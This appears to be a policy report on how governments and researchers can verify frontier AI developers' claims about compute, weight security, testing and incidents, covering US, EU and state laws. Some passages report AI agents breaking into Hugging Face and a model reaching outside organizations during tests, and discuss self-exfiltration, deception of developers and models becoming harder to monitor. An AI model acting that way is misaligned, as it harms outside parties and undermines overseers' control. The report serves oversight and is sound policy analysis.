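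As attackers improve, a company's claim to be "at SL3" becomes ambiguous. It could mean that the company has the measures on RAND's 2024 list, or that it can withstand a crime syndicate today. The first meaning can stay true for years while the second becomes false, because a syndicate with a strong AI model may be able to do what only state groups could do in 2024. Officials should ask which one a company means, and when somebody last tested it.

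Testing once a year may no longer be enough. At METR's latest rate, AI time horizons grow about tenfold in a year. That rate is for research and software tasks, not attacks on companies, so it is only a rough guide to how fast a security test goes out of date. But defenders can use the same models. If AI agents can find a way in within 12 hours, a company can test often and fix the flaws before a thief finds them.

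### Would a detailed report help a thief?

Companies can reasonably object that a full account of their defenses would show attackers where to look. To avoid this, Belfield proposes a brief public assurance and a confidential report, which would include the company's RAND level.

How much a report helps a thief depends on what it contains. RAND's lists are already public, so attackers learn little from hearing that a company uses hardware keys. A list of its business software would help them more, given how Cathedral got in. Unfixed flaws and the layout of the network clearly belong in the confidential report.

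A public statement that security is "sufficient" gives readers nothing to check. A company could add when its last outside test took place, who carried it out, and whether the most serious findings have been fixed. Disclosing that some remain unfixed could attract attackers, so the company might publish that answer only after a set time for repairs.

In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, Chaudhry (2024) suggested a format for confidential reports under a proposed US rule. Companies would first send the government a summary of all their security measures, then describe any changes each quarter. Analysts could see when a company had dropped a control, even if they couldn't judge how well the rest worked. Some laws already require companies to describe their weight security measures, but a description doesn't show whether anyone has tested those measures.

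### Security checks before a training run

Officials can examine much of a company's security before training begins, because the guards, access rules and networks should be in place before there are any weights to steal. They can learn years ahead about the measures that take longest, such as specially designed facilities. Test results come later and need regular updating.

Confirming a company's stated arrangements for securing its model weights requires access to its sites and records. Testing them also requires a skilled team and permission to attack real systems. Outsiders mostly learn of weaknesses after a breach, and only if someone discloses it.

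A count of security staff or authorized users should be accurate to within a few people. Overlooking a copy of the weights or a supplier with too much access is a more dangerous error, because a thief needs only one way in, and a security test that finds no weaknesses can't rule out such an omission.

If a company lacks a security control, officials have enough reason to ask the company to add it before its next large training run. They can also use security reports to decide where to offer help. The IAPS playbook, for example, suggests that the National Security Agency offer voluntary threat detection to the companies and data centers that hold frontier weights. To rely on a claim that the weights are safe from a foreign intelligence service, officials would need recent results from testers with comparable skill and resources who had tried to steal them.

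## Scored reviews of what companies publish

Researchers can review what a developer has published about its computing power, security or tests without access to its sites or records. Several groups have done this for many companies at once and scored the results, which show what companies choose to disclose and what they withhold.

### Who scored what

The broadest review covers foundation models, meaning general-purpose models that others can build on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses the compute used in its final training run. Of the 23 companies invited to report on themselves, seven agreed. The researchers compiled reports on six others from public documents, partly with an AI agent. The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image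 company Midjourney got 14 each.

A second review, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored 16 companies on eight voluntary commitments they made in 2023 and 2024. It split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored them using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (A table in the paper gives 23%, because it lists Palantir with full marks, while the text lists it among the zeros.) Only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly, so a company with a zero may have done the work without publishing anything about it.

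The most recent review is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence the institute had collected up to June 3. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades also reflect conduct and policy positions, so a company could be very open and still get a poor grade. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

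### Openness by kind of fact

The table shows how many companies disclosed each item. A dash means that the review gives no such count.

| Kind of fact | Item | Wan and colleagues (13 companies) | Wang and colleagues (16) | Future of Life Institute (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Amount used in the final training run | 2 | – | – |
| Compute | How the company divides compute among teams | 3 | – | – |
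| Timing | Length of the final training run | 3 | – | – |
| Timing | Plans for future models, features or products | 9 | – | – |
| Data centers | Who provided the computers | 9 | – | – |
| Weight security | Measures against theft | 8 | 4, or 5 with Palantir | Not graded, because companies disclose too little |
| Staffing | Organization chart of the teams behind the model | 3 | – | – |
| Governance | Published whistleblower policy | – | – | 2 |
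| Test results | Capabilities | 12 | 16 | – |
| Test results | Risks or safety | 4 | 5 | – |

None of the reviews has an indicator for where a model was trained or when training began.

The averages also make frontier developers look more open about compute than they are. IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, each earned all nine points for compute. Without them, the average compute score falls from 26% to 12%. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together earned 4 of 45 possible points. Three were for saying that they used their own computers, and one was for Meta's estimate of carbon emissions. They earned 35% of the points for capabilities and 40% of the points for risks.

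These five publish more where checking is harder, but probably not for that reason. Capability and risk results are about equally hard for an outsider to check, yet three times as many companies published capability results as risk results. Nine companies also said who provided their computers, which is easy to check. A better explanation is how each disclosure affects the company. Good capability results attract customers, while risk results can invite lawsuits, as Wan and colleagues point out. Saying that it trained a model on its own computers does Google no harm.

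### How fully companies write up their tests

Of the 12 companies that published capability results, only two released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. Only IBM did so for risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions.

Reports on chemical and biological tests often give outsiders too little information to judge the tests' quality. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues' *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) addresses this problem with a checklist of 28 criteria. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three frontier model reports from spring 2025 with the checklist. All three came out before the checklist existed, so their developers had not agreed to follow it. A company could meet every criterion while describing a weak test, but readers could then see that it was weak.

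The Future of Life Institute's panel gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ each for risk assessment. All three had documented how they elicited their models' capabilities, including in tests on "helpful-only" versions. But no company had run trials with people to measure how much its flagship model would help them cause harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its tests.

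The institute also asked how outside testing related to internal deployment. Only OpenAI answered, saying that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". A government that waited for those results would learn about the model only after it was already in broad use inside the company.

### Why companies stay silent about compute

Companies can report compute and staffing without testing a model, so they probably withhold this information for commercial or security reasons. The reviews provide several ways to test this explanation.

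IBM and Writer show that a company can report compute in full, but they may have had less to hide. IBM put the total cost of its model at only $10 million. Companies that disclosed a fact and later stopped are stronger evidence, because they probably still could report it. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported 6 × 10²³ FLOP for its model in 2024 but gave no figure for its 2025 model.

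Google says it endorses an industry method for counting compute but won't publish the result, citing "the risk of disclosure of trade secrets". In its view, competitors or attackers could combine a FLOP figure with the number of parameters and a summary of the training data to work out how Google builds its models. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic says that the information is proprietary and that secrecy protects its competitive advantage.

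Google's argument is reasonable if a company had to publish all these figures together. It is weaker for a single compute total, and weaker still for a confidential report to a government, where the remaining danger is a leak.

Companies seem to withhold information more for commercial secrecy than for security. Details of how a company protects its weights would probably help a thief more than a FLOP total would, yet eight companies described their protections and only two gave the total. The eight include Anthropic and Google, which both cite security as a reason for not disclosing other information. Wan and colleagues think companies can meet the security indicator with little or no loss of security. The comparison with FLOP totals is limited, though, because a company can describe its protections in general terms, while a FLOP total is a specific number.

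Companies do leave out some facts for other reasons. Google says there is no standard way to report environmental impacts, so a lack of agreed methods can affect whether some facts are published. Effort also matters, since companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high on average as those that left the work to the researchers. For 59% of the indicators on data, compute and other inputs, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point. But Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI all wrote reports and still withheld their compute totals, so governments probably won't get these figures just by asking companies to publish them.

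### Are companies becoming less open?

The average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Part of the fall happened because the test got harder. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same 100 indicators as the first edition, but the 2025 edition kept only nine of them unchanged. That edition also added four companies, all of which scored below the average.

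Still, seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse in 2025. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35, while IBM and Writer improved. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of invited companies that agreed to submit a report dropped from 74% to 30%. That figure doesn't depend on the choice of indicators. Together with the facts OpenAI and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing, it suggests that companies really have become less open, though probably by less than 17 points.

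Weight security may be an exception. Wan and colleagues found more evidence of protective measures than Wang and colleagues had, partly because some companies made new disclosures for the index. The two reviews cover different companies and use different criteria, so the improvement is hard to measure.

### How far to trust the scores

In both yes-or-no reviews, two people scored every item independently before discussing their disagreements. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores in the transparency index and on 75.6% of the 480 scores in the White House study. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute many of the disagreements to vague commitments, such as one to protect children. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't calculate how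 closely its experts agreed, but the experts' comments sometimes differ. For companies that had published little about whistleblowing, for example, some found almost nothing to assess, while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation either.

Some scoring choices also distort the averages. The White House study gives its highest average, 92%, to watermarking and similar ways of marking AI-made audio and images. Many companies earned those points because they don't make audio or image models.

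Companies could object to their draft transparency scores. The corrections and new disclosures that followed raised the average by almost 10 points and AI21 Labs' score by 19. Small differences between companies therefore mean little, especially as the final paper lists Anthropic's score as 43 in one place and 46 in another.

The White House study rejected some companies' claims about themselves. Meta said that publishing material about its models fulfilled its promise to share information, but the researchers counted only sharing that went beyond what the public could see. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government. Both had agreements that gave a US government institute access to their models for testing.

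A high score shows that a company published something, but not that it is true. The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. In the institute's survey, the Chinese developer Z.ai ticked every emergency measure on the list, including a duty roster staffed around the clock and a tested way to roll back a model worldwide within 12 hours. An inspector could confirm both from schedules and logs, but the expert panel had only Z.ai's answer. The experts also found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud were not consistent with their policies. Meta, for instance, had enforced an agreement that barred criticism of the company.

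Governments may also know more than public documents show. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* notes that several developers share many test details with national AI safety institutes. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) observes that developers increasingly share information privately. A company that scores zero for disclosing its compute may already have given the figure to a regulator.

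## What reporting laws have asked for and received

Governments have required frontier AI developers to report some of these facts since January 2024. The United States began with a survey. The European Union followed with reporting duties it can now enforce, and California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws. Most of the answers are confidential, so the public knows much more about the questions than about the companies' answers.

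### The American survey and the proposed rule

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing powerful models and from owners of very large computing clusters. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. That September the bureau proposed a permanent reporting rule (Federal Register, 2024).

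The bureau relied on the Defense Production Act, a law meant to ensure that American industry can supply the military. The act lets the government demand reports, inspect a company's books and premises, and take sworn testimony. Officials could have used these powers to check a compute figure or a cluster's location themselves.

The duty to report would have applied to training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations and to acquiring or developing a cluster with fast internal connections and a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second. The rule did not specify which number format to use for that peak. A cluster of 75,000 H100s would have been below the threshold with 16-bit numbers and above it with 8-bit numbers.

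Reporting would have had two stages. Four times a year, on the 15th of January, April, July and October, a company would email the bureau about any such activity planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover at least four topics:

1. Current and planned training, and how the company protects it from attack.
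2. Who owns and holds the model weights, and how the company protects them.
3. Results of red-team tests, and what the company has done to meet its safety goals.
4. Other information about safety, reliability or national security.

The executive order also required cluster owners to report the location and total computing power of each cluster.

The quarterly notice and the answers about ownership and location would not have depended on evaluation. A company could have sent the notice before it had a model to test. The answers about protection would have depended partly on evaluation, and the red-team results would have depended on it.

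The amount of warning would have depended on when the company made its plans. If a company had planned on April 1 to start a run on September 1, the bureau would have heard by April 15, four and a half months ahead, and could have had detailed answers by mid-May. But if the company had settled on a run on April 16 and started it on May 1, it could have waited until July 15 to report it, almost 11 weeks after the start. Since large runs usually last two to four months, training might have been nearly over. This is a realistic problem because companies often commit their chips to a run only days or weeks ahead, although the bureau could have argued that earlier hardware planning already counted as a plan.

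The bureau expected the paperwork to take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. Split equally among 15 companies, that would be about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of work for one person. That is a small burden for companies that can afford such clusters. The bureau was more concerned about secrecy, calling the information "extremely sensitive" and asking for advice on how to collect and store it.

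Secrecy also makes the survey's results hard to assess. The Defense Production Act forbids the government to publish companies' answers to such surveys unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defense. The proposed rule contains one related figure, an estimate that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. The bureau published this estimate more than seven months after sending the survey. The range could be wide because the bureau was still uncertain after the survey, or because it didn't want to reveal what companies had said.

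In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), officials described the survey as a pilot and said the rule would help them keep pace with AI. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, before the rule was final, and the quarterly notices never began. In 2024 the training threshold was higher than the compute used for all or virtually all existing models. The largest runs of 2025 probably passed it, so the rule would have started to produce regular reports around the time the order was revoked.

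### What the EU collects

The EU's rules apply at a lower level of compute. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, the AI Act's safety duties cover any company that has used at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the EU's AI Office grants a waiver.

The two-week deadline for telling the European Commission that a model will pass the threshold allows a much shorter maximum delay than the American proposal did, but companies don't have to list the large training runs they plan for the next six months. The Act also requires developers to keep technical documents that include the compute and time used for training, and to give them to the AI Office on request. Companies that have signed the Code of Practice, a set of detailed commitments for complying with the Act, send the office a report on each model's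 risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market.

The EU therefore gets a compute estimate first and test results later. It can get the duration of a training run, but perhaps only by asking. The notice and the technical documents don't have to include the data center's location.

The Code adds several commitments that officials could partly check from records:

- **Security.** A company must say which attackers its defenses should stop. At a minimum, these include outside attackers not working for a state, and insiders. A model that tries to copy itself out of the company counts as an insider.
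- **Outside testing.** Independent evaluators should get enough time with a model before release, and the Code recommends at least 20 business days. A company can skip them if the new model is similarly safe to an earlier one, or safer.
- **Responsibility.** The company must assign four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works.

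The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds that people in these roles need appropriate staff, money, information and compute. An official could check whether a company has named someone for each role and given them a budget, though deciding whether the budget is appropriate takes judgment.

Meta has not signed the Code, so it must show in another way that it complies with the Act. The Commission warns in its guidelines that companies that don't sign may receive more requests for information.

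Three civil society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, criticized the system in an open letter to EU leaders because its most demanding duties rely on what companies say about themselves. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the groups asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results.

### The first formal requests

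The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, get access to models for testing and order a company to reduce risks. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Detailed rules on testing models and imposing fines followed on August 10, in the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

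Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Developers of the most advanced models received extra questions about their safety duties. In September, Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that the EU had asked dozens of companies for information.

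Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes the requests and is based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner. The Commission asked developers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. Developers could use contracts and access logs to answer the question about evaluators. The questions about theft and monitoring would yield mixed disclosures, because a company can describe its defenses without knowing whether they work.

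The EU AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but many had published very little or nothing. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted companies that had not published the required form or had ignored informal questions. Officials could check whether a company had published the form without testing its models.

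A second round of requests in October concerned the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and an Anthropic model's access to three outside organizations during testing. On October 9, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating them. According to Constantin's summary of the Euronews report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient.

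In a speech in Dublin on October 14, Virkkunen confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, but she did not name the companies. A Commission spokesperson later said that the Commission was assessing replies from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

In November the Commission asked the two companies for more detail. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. Server logs and dated policy documents could answer most of these questions. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, a question nobody can answer well without experiments on the models.

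The Commission has few people for this work. Before enforcement began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. They have to assess the largest developers' replies and run any model tests.

### Does the AI Act cover models before release?

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to the October cases. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". Both companies' incidents happened during tests. If the exclusion covers these tests, the Commission may have no power over some of the most important events before a release.

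*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking think the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Other parts of the system give this argument some support, since the Commission treats a model's life as starting with its main training run and requires notice of large models before they are finished. But those rules don't settle whether a company can be fined for what a model does in a test.

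A government that can ask about a model only after its release will learn about it too late to prepare for its internal use. The American proposal avoided this problem by requiring a company to report once it planned a large enough training run, whether or not it ever released the model.

### Three state laws

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ FLOP. The strictest duties are for developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, work with outside parties and protect their model weights.

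The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own framework. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. Together, these give companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because it is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to give evaluators "appropriate access" than a promise to give them four weeks with every model.

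SB 53 uses compute to decide which companies it covers, but Kodama and Chen describe no duty to report a compute total, the dates of a training run or the location of a data center. California can infer from a company's compliance that the company has started at least one run above 10²⁶ FLOP. The state can't tell whether the run used twice that amount or twenty times as much, or whether another is about to begin.

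New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires more detailed frameworks and faster incident reports than California's law, but Kodama and Chen describe the two as otherwise quite similar. New York has already opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Since both laws resemble California's, they probably don't collect compute totals, run dates or sites either.

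The table compares the American proposal, which never took effect, with the EU's rules and the state laws.

| Kind of fact | US proposal of 2024 | EU Act and Code | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Notice of runs above 10²⁶ operations | Estimate in the notice, total in technical documents | Used only as a threshold | No known duty to report a total |
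| Timing of runs | Plans for the next six months | Time spent on training, in technical documents | No duty | No known duty |
| Data centers | Large clusters, with location and computing power | No duty to give the location | No duty | No known duty |
| Weight security | Physical and cyber protection | Attackers to be stopped, and measures against them | Published description | Similar to California |
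| Staffing and governance | Resources for cybersecurity | Who is responsible for risk, and their resources | Governance described in the framework | Similar, with more detail in New York |
| Tests and risks | Red-team results | Report on each model before release | Risk assessments, including internal use | Similar to California |
| Incidents | No separate duty | 2 to 15 days | 24 hours or 15 days | 72 hours in New York |
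| Outside checks | Inspection and sworn testimony | Documents and access to models | No routine check | Annual audits in Illinois from 2028 |

The state laws collect the least information about compute, timing and data centers, which are the facts in the table that can be confirmed without testing a model. They focus on security, governance and risk assessment, where the quality of a disclosure depends much more on the company's own work.

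### Trust but verify

The purpose of the state laws partly explains this. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026), the Carnegie Endowment's November report on California's SB 53, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies then verify the claims.

The second half of that arrangement is still weak. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so California would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of its attorney general. ARI campaigns for stronger AI rules, but the Carnegie report points to some of the same gaps. It says California needs better capacity to evaluate AI and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.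 A year after the law passed, the report was still advising the state on which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency.

Whistleblowers could fill part of the gap. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing risk if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. All of a company's employees in California are protected if they report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law by the company. This could work quite well for plain facts, since an employee who knows when a model went into use can contradict a false date without being an expert on evaluation. But an employee can't report a company for concealing its compute total if the law never required the company to disclose it.

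Illinois's audits will be a more regular check. An auditor can compare a company's promises with its records, which will be most useful when the promises are specific. But the first audits will come two years after SB 53 took effect, and companies may have trained several generations of models by then.

### Reports on internal use

SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months unless a company and the office agree on another reasonable schedule.

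Three months is long compared with the time recent models spent in internal use before release. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before its release. If the summaries fall on fixed dates 91 days apart, the chance that one falls in a given 42-day period is 42/91, or about 46%. A model like Mythos would therefore be slightly more likely than not to go from first internal use to release between two summaries. Even a summary that fell within those six weeks might not mention the model, since the duty covers the company's risk assessments and not the start of internal use.

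Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, propose a single report that would satisfy California, New York and the EU. A company would write one whenever it started using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would argue in it that this use is safe. This trigger is better suited to early warning than a fixed date. It still requires some testing, however, because someone has to decide whether the new model is substantially more capable than the last one.

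A short notice of first internal use, sent only to the government, would avoid that judgment. Maheshwari and colleagues already favor the same confidentiality for indicators of insider threats.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The EU and the states set very different deadlines for reporting when something goes wrong.

| Rules | Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days |
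| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | A person's death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| New York, from 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |

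When a reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill gives the deadline as 15 days from the incident, but under the law as passed, the period starts when the company discovers the incident. OpenAI discovered on July 20 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a week after their last intrusion. If every deadline had applied and run from July 20, reports would have been due in New York by July 23, in the EU by July 25 and in California by August 4. OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly on July 21, before any of these dates, but a legal deadline makes more difference when a company would prefer not to disclose.

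California might never have received a report of that break-in. Its law covers four kinds of incident. Two involve death or injury, either from loss of control over a model or from unauthorized access to its weights. The third is a catastrophic risk that materializes, which means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the Assembly's analysis. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, except in tests designed to provoke deception. The Hugging Face break-in caused no known deaths and happened during an evaluation, so OpenAI could have argued that none of the four applied. Under the EU's Code, a serious cybersecurity breach is reportable in itself.

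The Code also requires updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must explain the cause and the chain of events. Officials can confirm much of the chain of events from logs, but finding out why a model acted as it did may take experiments.

Starting in 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized summaries each year of the incident reports it receives, according to the security company ObjectSecurity. Because the summaries combine reports from several companies, they may show how common incidents are without letting outsiders check any individual incident.

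### The White House accord

The federal government now relies partly on voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on "Super Intelligence," the administration's name for all AI (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

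Both promises are easy to check. A signed contract shows that a company has hired an auditor, and payroll records show whether the safety team has any members. An official could also ask whether the auditor does other paid work for the company, since that might make the auditor reluctant to criticize it. Researchers would have much less to argue about in scoring a promise to hire an auditor by a certain date than they did with the vaguer commitments of 2023.

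The auditor might confirm that every required review took place and still not know whether the company's controls are good enough, such as whether the reviewers would have noticed a dangerous model. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring an auditor. Until then, each auditor will have to use the company's own standards or choose others.

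The accord is voluntary, so a company that misses the deadline breaks no law, though the White House could still name it in public or ask what went wrong. No federal rule has replaced the 2024 proposal, which would have required quarterly notices of training runs and clusters.

### Has any government acted on a reported fact?

The clearest case so far is incident reporting in the EU. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act. The Commission later demanded details from OpenAI and Anthropic, and on October 9 it convened a special meeting of its scientific advisers on models that escape control. The break-ins had already happened, so officials had reason to ask questions without needing a benchmark.

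The companies had also disclosed the incidents publicly, so the Commission might have acted without any formal report. The Commission did not respond very quickly. It reportedly demanded information from OpenAI 80 days after the company's public disclosure, and was still assessing the replies in early December. By then more than four months had passed since the disclosure, which is longer than METR's latest doubling time for AI time horizons.

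The copyright requests are a second case, in which officials acted because a required disclosure was missing. If every large developer has to file a form, officials can see who hasn't and write to them, which is one of the simplest uses of a reporting duty.

Compute determines which companies the laws cover, but no government appears to have publicly changed a decision because a company reported a particular compute total, training date or site. Most such reports would be confidential, so officials may have used them without saying so. For example, the American survey could have influenced defense planning.

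In 2026, OpenAI voluntarily delayed GPT-6 Astra after its own tests, and the export control order that cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5 followed a warning from another company. Neither of these better-known interventions resulted from a routine report on how a model was trained.

The EU could soon go further. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission would not say at the time which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU. According to Stanciuc, by December it was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. The Commission itself said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. If it opens the investigations, it can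 establish from logs what the agents broke into and when, but to justify a fine it must also show that the Act covers what happened and that the companies failed in their duties.
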